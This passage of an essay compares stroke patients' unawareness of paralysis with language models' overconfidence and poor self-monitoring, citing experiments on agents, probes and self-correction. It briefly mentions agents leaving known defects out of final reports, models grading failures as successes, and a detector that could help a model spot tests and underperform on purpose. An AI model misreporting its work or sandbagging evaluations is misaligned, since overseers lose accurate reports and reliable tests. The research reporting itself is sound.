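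The models' choices were mostly sensible given their forecasts. If a model forecasts an 80% chance of success, its expected profit on a contract is 60 cents, so it should accept. If the true chance is 50%, the expected profit is zero. Barkan and colleagues found that each model accepted contracts fairly consistently above some threshold of its own forecast, and that the thresholds implied the models were risk-averse. This explains how a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more offers. The poor results came from optimistic forecasts, much as a patient might sensibly decide to walk to the bathroom because she wrongly believes her leg works.

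Models can predict their own accuracy better when they are told which of their earlier answers were right or wrong. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 26 openly available models to predict their accuracy on 11 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading text. Their predictions were off by an average of 22 percentage points. When the prompt included 15 of the model's earlier answers to questions of the same kind, marked right or wrong, the average error fell to 12 points. When it included the same answers without the marks, the error fell only to 19 points.

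These models therefore differ from most of the unaware patients with the gloves. Those patients could see that they had failed, but did not revise their forecasts on the left. The models revised their forecasts when told the results, but could hardly tell from their own answers which ones were wrong. GPT-4.1 in the contract game resembles the patients more closely, because it was informed of each failure and went on forecasting as before.

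### Failures a model has to notice for itself

Outside such experiments, often nobody tells a model that it has failed. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University news release by Bittel, describes an early study in which Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues compared people with four chatbots. Both groups predicted how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and identifying sketches, and afterwards estimated how well they had done. Both were overconfident at first. Cash gives the example of people who predict 18 correct answers, get 15, and then lower their estimate to 16. The chatbots, if anything, tended to become more confident after the task. Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated 14.40.

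Gemini's error looks more like a monitoring failure than a failure to update, because its estimate of what it had just done was wrong. The study used several generations of chatbots over two years, and all of them are now old.

Barkan and colleagues tested ten somewhat newer models on longer tasks. The models had to fix faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and forecast their success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but they also gained it slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at forecasting than the others.

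Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a different pattern on 100 harder software tasks. They did not ask the agent doing the work. A separate agent, running on the same model, inspected the work at several stages and estimated the chance of success:

| Model | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished work | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
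| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, then rose when an agent reviewed the finished code. This rise resembles the patients' rebound on the left but probably has a different cause. The doubts grew about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so they were mostly not a response to failure. The final reviewer also saw only the task and the finished code, so it could not have ignored the earlier doubts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that it became more confident because the code looked plausible. In one case, an agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. Another agent that saw the finished code estimated 82%, and the code failed.

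The timing may also depend on the kind of work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that in long web-research tasks, a model's stated confidence predicted failure poorly at first and much better near the end, though the model remained overconfident throughout.

Later models still misjudge finished work, but no longer all in the same direction. In a programming test reported in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores by 20 percentage points on average and gave themselves high marks even for failed tasks. OpenAI's Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. On one task involving the PHP programming language's source code, both Sol and Opus 5 recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed scores of around 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. Of these results, this one comes closest to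 the belief-updating account, because both models lowered their estimates far too little after noticing a problem.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) tested whether a warning would help. In this engineering benchmark, agents can check their work against some test cases, but their final score depends on others that they cannot see. The same model then read the log of the work and forecast that score, with a prompt that pointed out the difference between the two sets of cases. Every model's average forecast was still too high, by 13 to 40 points. Where the hidden cases differed from the visible ones by design, the models predicted only 27% of the actual drop in score.

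### From one conversation to the next

Even a model that learns well from its failures in one conversation may begin the next with its old forecast. Everything Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned in the contract game came from text in its context. Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so without some form of memory it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Under the updating rule, this means the new estimate does not become the prior for the next conversation. A patient whose forecast rebounds within minutes has a different problem, because she may still remember the failure.

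Developers can make a model's failures change its expectations by training it on its results. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that before such training, the stated confidence of ten open models was almost unrelated to their accuracy, and that training substantially improved the match in all ten. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of visual task left out of the training. The models had overestimated their accuracy by 13 to 16 points before training, and afterwards their average forecasts were within about 2 points of their actual accuracy. But when asked which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on, they chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Choosing the kind that other models did better on was correct at least 94% of the time.

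So the training corrected the models' general level of confidence but taught them little about their particular weaknesses. Some newer models may not need it, because they underestimate their accuracy. Before any training by Kim and Moon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted an accuracy 18 points below what it achieved, and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted one 12 points below.

The alternative is to store past results outside the model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, recorded each task a model had attempted, its stated confidence and whether it had succeeded. For a new task, their software finds the 50 most similar past attempts with about the same stated confidence and calculates the share that succeeded. If the model's confidence on those attempts was about 90% but it solved only six in ten, the result is 60%. The model then processes the records and generates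 a new confidence estimate, and the software averages the two figures.

On tasks that required operating simulated apps, average discrimination across four models, measured by the AUC, rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Part of that gain comes from the software's arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the models themselves revised their expectations by that much.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. *FutureSim* (2026) had agents forecast world events and update their forecasts as news arrived. The agents did better when they could save notes, but they sometimes treated their own earlier reasoning as fact, which made them overconfident. They also stayed too close to their starting forecasts, even when those came from a weaker model. Like the patients with the word puzzle, they were slow to revise beliefs unrelated to their own abilities.

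A record of past attempts is also less useful when its grades are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues let a model grade its own past work, the record was less useful than one with no grades at all, because the model had marked its most confident failures as successes. Grades from a separate AI judge matched the correct ones 91% of the time and preserved most of the benefit.

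## Knowledge that does not reach the report, in patients and in models

Some patients deny a paralysis but behave as though they know about it, which neurologists call implicit awareness. They may insist that they can walk and then ask for help when they try. Unlike the patients in the gloves study, who admitted that they had failed but kept their high expectations, these patients may admit nothing, so only their behaviour suggests that they have registered the problem.

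Healthy people also act on information they cannot report. Participants in Fourneret and Jeannerod's cursor experiment corrected their movements without noticing that their hands were off course. Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, describe a proposal by Roland Vocat and Patrik Vuilleumier that the brain checks movements with two parallel systems. One automatically registers that a movement has missed its goal and depends mainly on structures beneath the cortex. The other makes the person aware of the error, but needs good feedback and attention. A stroke that damaged only the second system could leave a patient adjusting to a paralysis while sincerely denying it.

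### Lifting a tray of glasses

A one-handed grip near the middle of a tray suggests that a patient knows about the paralysis. Moro and colleagues looked for this grip in 12 patients with anosognosia and 12 who knew they were paralysed. They showed each patient five objects (a tray with six glasses on it, a saucepan, a basin, an umbrella and a wooden rod) and asked how many hands they would use to lift each one and hold it level. The patients with anosognosia said two, so the examiner demonstrated the two-handed lift and asked them to do it. The researchers then measured where the healthy hand gripped the object, with 0% at the right-hand end and 50% at the centre.

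The aware patients said they could use only one hand, and they gripped the centre. Five of the 12 patients with anosognosia also moved towards the centre, with an average position above 25%, which Moro and colleagues counted as implicit awareness. Two gripped the right-hand end every time, as if the left hand would take the other end. The remaining five moved inwards mainly for the two longest objects, the umbrella and the rod, perhaps only because the length of these objects drew their attention to the left. Neglect probably does not explain the grips at the right-hand end, because five aware patients with neglect gripped near the centre.

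In *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) compared the VATAm questionnaire answers of 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage with their performance on tasks that were easier with two hands but possible with one. Patients with anosognosia tended to approach the tasks as if both hands worked, but patients' answers did not always match their behaviour.

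Some patients show the opposite mismatch. They describe their weakness correctly but misjudge what it prevents them from doing. One man in the tray study acknowledged nearly all of his difficulties in an interview, then said he would lift all five objects with both hands and gripped three of them at the very end. A later study by Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala, *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, used the test in which patients choose the easier of two everyday actions. Of 71 patients, 21% were unaware only on the questionnaire and 6% only on the choice test. The second group may be easy to overlook because they describe their weakness correctly.

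Not every experiment has found implicit awareness. In 1995 V. S. Ramachandran offered patients with anosognosia a choice between one-handed and two-handed tasks. They consistently chose the two-handed ones, and he concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of the paralysis.

### Slower answers about disability

Reaction times offer evidence that does not depend on how a patient uses the healthy hand. In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) measured how quickly patients responded to a target while words appeared as distractions. Words associated with disability slowed the patients with anosognosia and sped up the patients who knew about their paralysis. According to *Implicit Selective Attention*, a 2023 review, emotionally neutral words did not slow the patients with anosognosia in the same way.

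Three years later Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tried a harder task with 14 stroke patients, seven of whom had anosognosia (*Unconscious interference without conscious re-representation*, King's College London, 2010). Patients had to complete each sentence with an unrelated word, which meant suppressing the obvious one. Some sentences were about paralysis, some were about other unpleasant subjects and some were neutral. On another occasion the patients rated how relevant each sentence was to them.

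*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) reports that sentences about paralysis slowed patients with anosognosia more than other unpleasant sentences did, and that this difference was larger than in patients who were aware of their paralysis. Yet the patients with anosognosia denied that the sentences about paralysis applied to them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually. General distress is an unlikely explanation because the other unpleasant sentences slowed them less.

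The seventh patient had more damage to the cortex than the others, mostly in the frontal lobe. In the tray study, patients without implicit awareness tended to have damage to white matter deep in the brain, near the basal ganglia, and to part of the temporal lobe. It is unclear which damage removes implicit awareness, because the two studies used different tasks and the first comparison rests on a single patient.

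### The same question about someone else

To look for hidden knowledge, Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked stroke patients in a 2004 study to rate how well they could do various tasks, and how well the examiner could do them if the examiner were in the patient's condition. The study had more than 60 patients (*Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* describes the sample). Some rated the examiner lower than themselves. Cocchini and colleagues cite the study as evidence that patients may indirectly acknowledge a paralysis when asked to imagine it in someone else.

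This question differs from asking about another paralysed patient. Moro and colleagues asked 11 of their patients whether they could do ten things, such as drive a car or cut meat, and then whether another paralysed patient, who sat in front of them in a wheelchair, could do them. Three patients misjudged only themselves, and two of these were wrong about themselves on all ten actions and right about the other patient on all ten. They clearly understood what paralysis prevents people from doing, but they could have seen that the other patient was paralysed. In Marcel's version the examiner was healthy, so a low rating had to come either from something the patient had registered about his own condition or from a guess that the doctor must have a reason for asking.

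### Habit, emotion and partial awareness

Habit could explain some of the one-handed grips. The patients in the tray study had been paralysed for 75 days on average, long enough to learn to lift things with one hand without thinking. The five who gripped nearer the centre had been paralysed for an average of 97 days and the other seven for 58, calculated from the published dates. With so few patients this difference could be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if habit played a part.

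Others may have been partly aware. One of the five acknowledged in the interview that his arm and leg were paralysed, and overestimated only what he could do in daily life, so his grip may reflect knowledge he could report. Another averaged 25.2%, barely above the cutoff. A grip at the right-hand end is also ambiguous. If the brain still plans movements for the paralysed hand, as the line-and-circle drawing task suggested, those plans might pull the healthy hand to the end of the tray regardless of what the patient knows.

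Partial awareness is less convincing as a full explanation, however. In a second task, Moro and colleagues asked the same 12 patients to judge their ability to do five two-handed actions, such as dealing cards, before, during and after trying. Three became markedly more aware, but none was among the five who had gripped nearer the centre. Scores on the two tasks were negatively correlated (−0.68). If implicit awareness were simply a weak form of ordinary awareness, the same patients should have done well on both.

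The reaction times could have an emotional explanation. Doctors and relatives keep telling these patients that they are paralysed, and the patients keep disagreeing. A sentence about paralysis might slow them because the subject upsets them, which would show that they remember the dispute but not that they believe they are paralysed. Nardone and colleagues compared their result with repression, and *Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* counts implicit awareness as evidence for psychological defence. Langer and Bogousslavsky do not decide between partial awareness, denial, coping and nonconscious processing. The reaction times are still good evidence that information about the paralysis affects these patients, even if it is unclear in what sense they know about it.

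### Asking models about their own weights

Izawa and colleagues looked for a similar gap in language models. Using a probe, they could determine from a model's internal activations whether its weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits, although the model's own answers were unreliable. They tested four models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 8 and 32 billion weights, and quantised them with three methods that round the weights differently. For two of their three questions, they told the model there was an even chance that it had been modified or quantised.

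The unquantised models did not answer reliably either, so a wrong answer from a quantised model is not necessarily caused by damage. In many cases there was also little damage to notice, as most 8-bit versions scored within 0.6 percentage points of the originals on two general benchmarks. The exception was Gemma, which lost 19 to 23 points under one method. The 4-bit version of the bigger Qwen model had the largest loss, 43 points on one benchmark. Failure to report a change is closest to anosognosia in cases like these, where the model has lost an ability. An 8-bit model that works as well as the original is unaware of a technical fact about itself, but it hardly has a deficit.

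Stroke patients sometimes become aware of their deficits again after watching a video of themselves, so Izawa and colleagues tried a similar test on the models. They put a general question and the model's answer in its context, then asked about its condition again. The models did no better. This result is weaker evidence of a failure of self-observation than it may seem, because even a trained classifier could barely tell the three versions' text apart. The text therefore showed the models much less about their condition than a video of a motionless arm shows a patient.

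Izawa and colleagues then trained the unquantised models on 42,000 examples to see whether they could learn to recognise text from the quantised versions:

| Task after training | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind a single text | 35–39% | 33% |
| Choose between two texts | 58–64% | 50% |
| Choose among three texts, one from each version | 61–63% | 33% |

When shown three texts side by side, the trained models picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but confused the other two. The 4-bit versions' writing was therefore detectably different, but only when compared with text from a less degraded version. A model in ordinary use has no such text.

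### Teaching a model to name its precision

The internal signal was much stronger, so Izawa and colleagues tried to teach the models to report it. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. They attached the same adapter to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model and trained it to minimise

loss = (1 / 3K) Σₘ Σₚ −log P(yₚ | xₘ, Wₚ, θ)

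Here xₘ is one of K prompts asking for the model's precision, Wₚ is the fixed weights at precision p (16, 8 or 4 bits), yₚ is the correct answer for that precision, and θ is the adapter. P is averaged over the answer's word fragments on a logarithmic scale. The prompt and the adapter are the same for all three versions but the correct answer differs, so the adapter can reduce the loss below the level of guessing only by using differences that the weights produce inside the model.

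The adapter's accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100%, including on question wordings left out of the training. The researchers then repeated the training on two of the models, using three identical 16-bit copies of each, labelled as 16-, 8- and 4-bit. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the adapter must have been using internal differences in the original experiment.

But the skill did not transfer to models quantised differently. 8-bit models quantised with another method all answered "16-bit" when Izawa and colleagues attached the adapter to them. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers kept the method and changed only how many weights it rounded as a group. Training on two methods did not fix the problem.

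The likely reason is that each method leaves its own pattern in the activations, and the adapter learned which pattern went with which answer. A model with a general awareness of damage should have detected a change under an unfamiliar method, even if it could not name the precision. The models' other answers also suggest learned labelling. After training, and with their own text in the context, the quantised versions more often said that they were quantised or abnormal, but so did the unquantised ones. The models had learned to give the right number of bits without reliably connecting it to whether anything had changed.

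Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to recognise its normal state and report any departure from it, which might allow it to detect methods of tampering that were absent from its training. They turned off step-by-step reasoning throughout, so their results do not show whether a model could determine its condition through such reasoning. A reliable detector could help reveal tampering, but it could also help a model recognise its circumstances and deliberately underperform on a test.

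### Looking for answers that ignore the image

The precision of a model's weights is known, so researchers can check a probe's results against it. *Mirage Probes*, published in June 2026, examines something harder to verify, whether a vision-language model uses an image it has received. A model might ignore an X-ray and give the answer it would have given without one, and its reply would look the same as if it had used the image.

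They therefore inferred the labels by putting each question to the model with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and were similarly worded, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like". They also paraphrased each question four times. Where the paraphrases produced both labels, they paired one answer of each kind about the same image, so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising the topic.

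The main analysis covered two open models, Ovis with 2 billion weights and Qwen with 32 billion. The table compares a probe trained on activations from these pairs with a classifier that used only the answers' text. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Questions | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis | Radiology | 75% | 62% |
| Ovis | College subjects | 65% | 58% |
| Ovis | Expert medicine | 68% | 67% |
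| Qwen | Radiology | 72% | 59% |
| Qwen | College subjects | 58% | 55% |
| Qwen | Expert medicine | 57% | 45% |

The activations seem to contain some information that the words do not, most clearly for radiology. The advantage is small elsewhere, and the researchers had only 18 matched answers from Ovis on expert medicine for training. Another probe, trained on the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, reached 97% on radiology questions. But the labels came from comparing the same two conditions, so the probe may partly have detected how the researchers made the labels.

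The labels are also uncertain. A model could guess from the question that an X-ray shows no pneumonia, then look at the X-ray and correctly reach the same answer. The researchers would label that answer mirage-like even though the model had used the image.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the wording gives away the answer and the model ignores the image. At other times the model builds a false image internally and answers from that, which would resemble a patient who mistakes imagery for sight. To measure how much the wording helps, the researchers calculated

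PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on college subjects and 0.30 on expert medicine, but −0.41 on radiology, where the question made the correct answer less likely. *Mirage Probes* interprets this as a sign that radiology mirages come from false images. But the index covers only correct answers, and a model could also guess wrongly from the wording without any internal image. The paper presents the two causes as a hypothesis and describes its evidence as correlational.

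### Information that a model may not use

A doctor can identify a stroke from a brain scan, but the scan does not show that the patient knows about it. Probe results need the same caution, because a probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples and can use any consistent difference between them. Rounding a model's weights changes its activations consistently, so it is not surprising that a probe can detect the change immediately after the first quantised layer. The probe can work even if nothing later in the model responds to that change.

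Researchers can show that a model uses the information only by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Lindsey did this by injecting the concept of bread into a model, which then more often accepted the word as its own. *Mirage Probes* includes no such intervention. The adapter experiment shows that a model can use information about its precision after training, but gives no evidence that it did so before. Agents that describe a defect while working but omit it from their final report are a different case, because their earlier descriptions show that they had registered it.

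The evidence from patients is stronger in this respect, despite its small samples. Researchers could detect implicit awareness without reading the paralysis from a brain scan, because it affected how patients gripped a tray or how quickly they finished a sentence. A comparable test for models would look for effects on their choices. Researchers could give a badly degraded 4-bit model Ackerman's Delegate Game, in which it can pass questions to a teammate. If the model denied that anything had changed but gave its teammate more of the questions it could no longer answer, it would resemble the patients who promised to use both hands and then reached for the middle of the tray.

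## Seeing oneself from outside, in patients and in models

Patients who deny a paralysis usually go on denying it when an examiner moves the paralysed arm into view. In 2009 Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tried showing a patient a video of herself instead. LM, a 76-year-old woman, had lost the use of her left side after a right-hemisphere stroke. She said she could walk and clap her hands, and she described walking around the ward and washing and dressing without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played 90 seconds of the footage back to her.

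Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, report that LM changed her mind as soon as the clip ended, saying that she had not been very realistic about her paralysis and that the video had changed her view of it. She was still aware of her paralysis four weeks later. Earlier treatments, such as stimulating the balance organs of the inner ear, had restored awareness only briefly. LM's scores on tests of memory and reasoning did not change, so a general improvement in her thinking probably does not explain her recovery of awareness. However, her depression score was now above average.

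LM's stroke was recent, and many patients recover awareness on their own in the first weeks. Fotopoulou's group acknowledged that LM might have been about to do so anyway.

### Two more patients, and a relapse

Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, describes two further attempts. Before and after each video, an examiner gave ED, an 88-year-old retired factory worker, Feinberg's questionnaire, which is scored from 0 (full awareness) to 10 (complete denial). Fifteen days after the stroke, her score for the arm fell from 8 to 4.5 when she watched herself. Five days later she was as unaware as before. A second viewing brought the score down to 1, and she began to cry. "I feel sad because I can't move it," she said. The next day her score was 5, although she remembered the session.

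By day 41 ED was fully aware that her arm was paralysed, but she still insisted that "even with the stroke, I can still walk". The researchers added 50 seconds of film that showed her leg. Her awareness of the leg improved after each of three viewings, with a partial relapse in between, and her score was 1 after the last one. She was still aware of both paralyses on day 82.

The leg results are better evidence that the video helped ED than the arm results are. Her arm score fell from 5 to 0 over about three weeks without further video, so some of that recovery was probably spontaneous. Her denial about her leg, however, had lasted almost six weeks before she first saw it on film. The examiner kept repeating the questions, so she might have learned the expected answers, but her distress suggests that she meant them.

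The other patient, FG, was a 70-year-old retired builder who had denied his paralysis in three assessments between 72 and 89 days after his stroke. Spontaneous recovery is less likely that late. While watching himself fail to move his arm, he said, "I thought that I would have recovered better." But when the examiner asked whether he could lift his leg, he replied, "Yes, I can, but in the video the leg did not move." His judgements of what he could do improved gradually. Those about two-handed actions did not differ significantly from his earlier ones until two weeks later, when his discrepancy score for them on the VATAm had fallen from 22 (severe) to 12 (moderate).

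Half an hour after watching his own video, FG also watched one of another paralysed man who knew about his condition, so we can't tell which video helped, or whether the conversations about them mattered more. A schizophrenia study that Besharati and colleagues summarise suggests that patients may not need to see themselves. In it, 21 patients watched themselves and 19 watched an actor with the same symptoms. Insight improved in both groups, with no clear difference between them.

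The improvement does not always last. Allum, Whittaker and Green (2025), in *Knowing and not knowing*, report that DT, a man in his fifties, became dramatically more aware after video sessions, but his denial later returned. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* counts video feedback among the more promising treatments but finds that results vary widely across treatments. Four single cases without control groups show that a patient can become aware after watching a video, sometimes for weeks, but not how often this happens, particularly since doctors may be less likely to write up patients who remained unaware after watching.

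### Why a recording might succeed where a direct look fails

A recording shows the patient's body from outside, after the attempt to move is over. Either the viewpoint or the timing could matter. On the monitoring account, the intended movement overrides what the patient sees, as it did when patients reported that a motionless rubber hand had moved. A patient watching a recording is not trying to move, so no intended movement overrides what they see. Alternatively, the brain may judge a body seen from outside differently from a body felt from within, and the stroke may have spared the ability to judge it from outside.

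A mirror could help separate these explanations, because it gives an outside view without the delay. Besharati proposes comparing mirrors with videos for this reason. The comparison would also need to control for neglect, because the videos may have worked simply by getting patients to look at the paralysed side for long enough. The laptop stood 20 cm to the right of the patient's midline, and the examiner drew the patient's attention back to it when it wandered.

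Researchers have also tested the outside viewpoint without film. *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, a 2022 study by Besharati's group, compared 17 patients unaware of their paralysis with 17 who were aware of it. The unaware patients showed more awareness when they answered questions about their own movement from someone else's viewpoint.

Besharati's thesis describes an experiment with the same design and number of patients. The examiner asked, for example, "Can you move your left arm as normal?" and, separately, whether the physiotherapist would think so. Patients answered three general questions and rated seven actions, such as tying a knot and climbing a ladder, for a total score from 0 (fully aware) to 100. The unaware patients' median was 59 from their own viewpoint and 46 from the physiotherapist's. The aware patients' medians were 8 and 5. Taking the physiotherapist's viewpoint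 therefore narrowed the gap between the groups by only about a fifth.

Some of that improvement may also reflect what patients had heard others say. A patient can know that the physiotherapist thinks she is paralysed and still disagree. ED similarly said that the doctors "must be right" about her stroke, but added, "I am not so sure". A video makes this less likely, because the patient sees the failed movement for herself.

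Patients also tend to judge other people's paralysis more accurately than their own. Besharati told 19 unaware patients stories about disability, some about the patient and some about another person, and 15 answered more accurately about the other person. In an older case, researchers showed a woman who denied her paralysis photographs of people with and without disabilities and asked who was most like her. She chose someone in a wheelchair.

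Beccherle and colleagues report that unaware patients have particular difficulty working out what other people think, especially when the subject is the patients' own paralysis. These patients may benefit from an outside viewpoint when an examiner supplies it but be unable to adopt one unprompted.

### Three ways to make a model look again

People use "self-correction" for several procedures that give a language model different amounts of help. If a user asks a model to check its answer in the same conversation, the model has the same information as before. If the user pastes the answer into a message as though someone else had written it, only the apparent author changes. If the user runs the model's code and sends back the test results, the model receives new evidence. Only the last procedure resembles showing a patient a film of a failed movement.

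In an experiment in *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning problems, researchers prompted models to find and fix their errors over up to five rounds. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.36%, mostly in the first two rounds. If researchers in such experiments send back only the wrong answers, the model can infer from the request that it made a mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) cites earlier work in which models gave poor feedback on their own answers when they had no answer key.

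Tsui's own experiment isolates the effect of the apparent author. It placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui compared the results using

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

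If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is apparently its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that were not trained to reason at length. It was smaller in two commercial models, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The models could therefore detect many errors that they left uncorrected in their own replies. But Tsui had planted these errors, and models' real mistakes are harder for them to detect. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Disguising the author therefore has limited practical use. A model that gets a sum wrong because it uses the wrong method will usually approve the same sum from someone else.

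### Why models let their own errors stand

The blind spot may come from the answer's position in the conversation rather than from favouritism. A model would often stop after giving an answer, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui's design always changes the apparent author and the position in the conversation together, so Tsui attributes the effect to "conversational role" and does not claim that models recognise their own authorship.

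A habit of stopping would also explain why adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though the word contains no information about what is wrong. "But" and "However" helped too, though less. In five collections of ordinary post-training examples, the median number of such words per example was zero, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length have seen many such corrections, so they probably have a smaller blind spot than the 14 models in the main test.

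Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. The activity differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or in the model's reply. When Tsui shifted the activity along that difference, the models corrected errors in their own replies. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the difference affects what the models do. "Wait" seems to work mostly through a different mechanism, so conversational role cannot be the only thing preventing correction.

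More recent work suggests that models often judge their own output leniently, and for more than one reason. Zhang and colleagues got more useful grades from a separate AI judge than from the model that had done the work. But when Kaddour and colleagues had fresh copies of a model review its finished code, those copies were overconfident too, even though they hadn't written the code earlier in the same conversation. Whatever led the first copy to write the code may also have led the fresh copies to rate it too highly.

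### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A healthy person can feel where their own arm is without looking, and nobody else can know its position in that way. Philosophers call this privileged access. If a model had something like it, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than another model could after studying the same record of that behaviour.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found some evidence that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. They trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether an answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained other models on the same record of behaviour and compared the predictions. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted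 Llama's only 31.8% of the time. The method did not work on more complex tasks.

In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for privileged access in 21 open models and did not find it. They measured the probability each model assigned to certain words and sentences, then asked it about them directly, for example whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, whereas privileged access should have produced a closer match.

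The two results are compatible. Binder's group trained its models to predict themselves, while Song's group tested whether models could report on themselves without such training. The outsiders also differed. GPT-4o is very unlike Llama, so Llama might have predicted itself better only because it was the closest available match. Song's comparison with near-twins removes most of that advantage. But a trained model might predict its answer by working out part of it internally, which would give it a real advantage over an outsider even without a general ability to examine itself. Izawa and colleagues' adapter also shows how narrow a trained self-report can be, since it learned to name a model's precision but failed on unfamiliar quantisation methods.

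Outsiders' records currently look more useful for predicting where a model will fail. Even after Kim and Moon's training, other models' results were a much better guide to a model's particular weaknesses than its own predictions were.

### Evidence that the model has to use

A model may learn little from seeing its own work unless someone has marked it. When Kim and Moon showed models their earlier answers, most of the improvement in their forecasts came from the marks. The quantised models that read their own text were shown no marks and became no better at reporting their condition.

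Even clear evidence may have little effect, as happened with GPT-4.1's forecasts in the contract game. Similarly, FG described the recording correctly, but his remark about his leg shows that he still believed he could lift it.

Developers can close part of this gap for models by having the surrounding software act on the evidence. The software around a coding agent can block a task from being marked complete while a test is failing. For a file review, it could compare the files assigned with the files opened, as Smyth and colleagues did afterwards, and return a list of the unopened ones before accepting a report. Such checks require neither insight from the model into its own work nor training that rewards honest reports. But they cover only what someone thought to test, and the agents in *OWE-Bench* still overestimated their scores after checking their work against the visible test cases.

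## Invented excuses for failure

Many patients offer a reason for the failure, unlike FG, who just insisted he could lift his leg. Ramachandran (1996), in *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression*, quotes patients who could not perform an action with the paralysed arm and said "I have arthritis" or "I don't feel like moving it right now". Kennepohl, in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, cites stranger replies from older papers. One man, asked to lift his arm, said, "I'm not Superman!" Another patient answered a request with "I am not in the theatre."

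### Explanations, refusals and false reports

Some patients asked to move a paralysed arm give an explanation, such as "I have arthritis", which accepts that the arm stayed still and names a cause. Others refuse, saying "I don't feel like moving it", which turns the failure into a choice. Others falsely report that they moved it. Ramachandran once asked a woman to point at his nose with her paralysed left hand. She said she was pointing and could see her hand about two inches from his nose.

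Only a false report fits the monitoring account, because a patient who explains or refuses has usually noticed that the arm did not move. *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body* notes that the neurologist Macdonald Critchley also distinguished between rationalising a paralysis, denying it, and denying it with confabulation. Some replies fall between types. "I'm not Superman!" is a refusal, but it comes close to admitting the paralysis because it treats lifting an arm as a superhuman feat.

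*The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) gives an idea of how common false reports are. Examiners at a New York hospital asked 29 unaware patients, typically about a day after a stroke, to grab the examiner's hand with the left hand, and then asked, "Did you do it?" Thirteen patients said no, nine said yes, and seven were silent or said something irrelevant. When the examiners asked 24 of the patients to lift both arms, 12 claimed to have lifted the left one.

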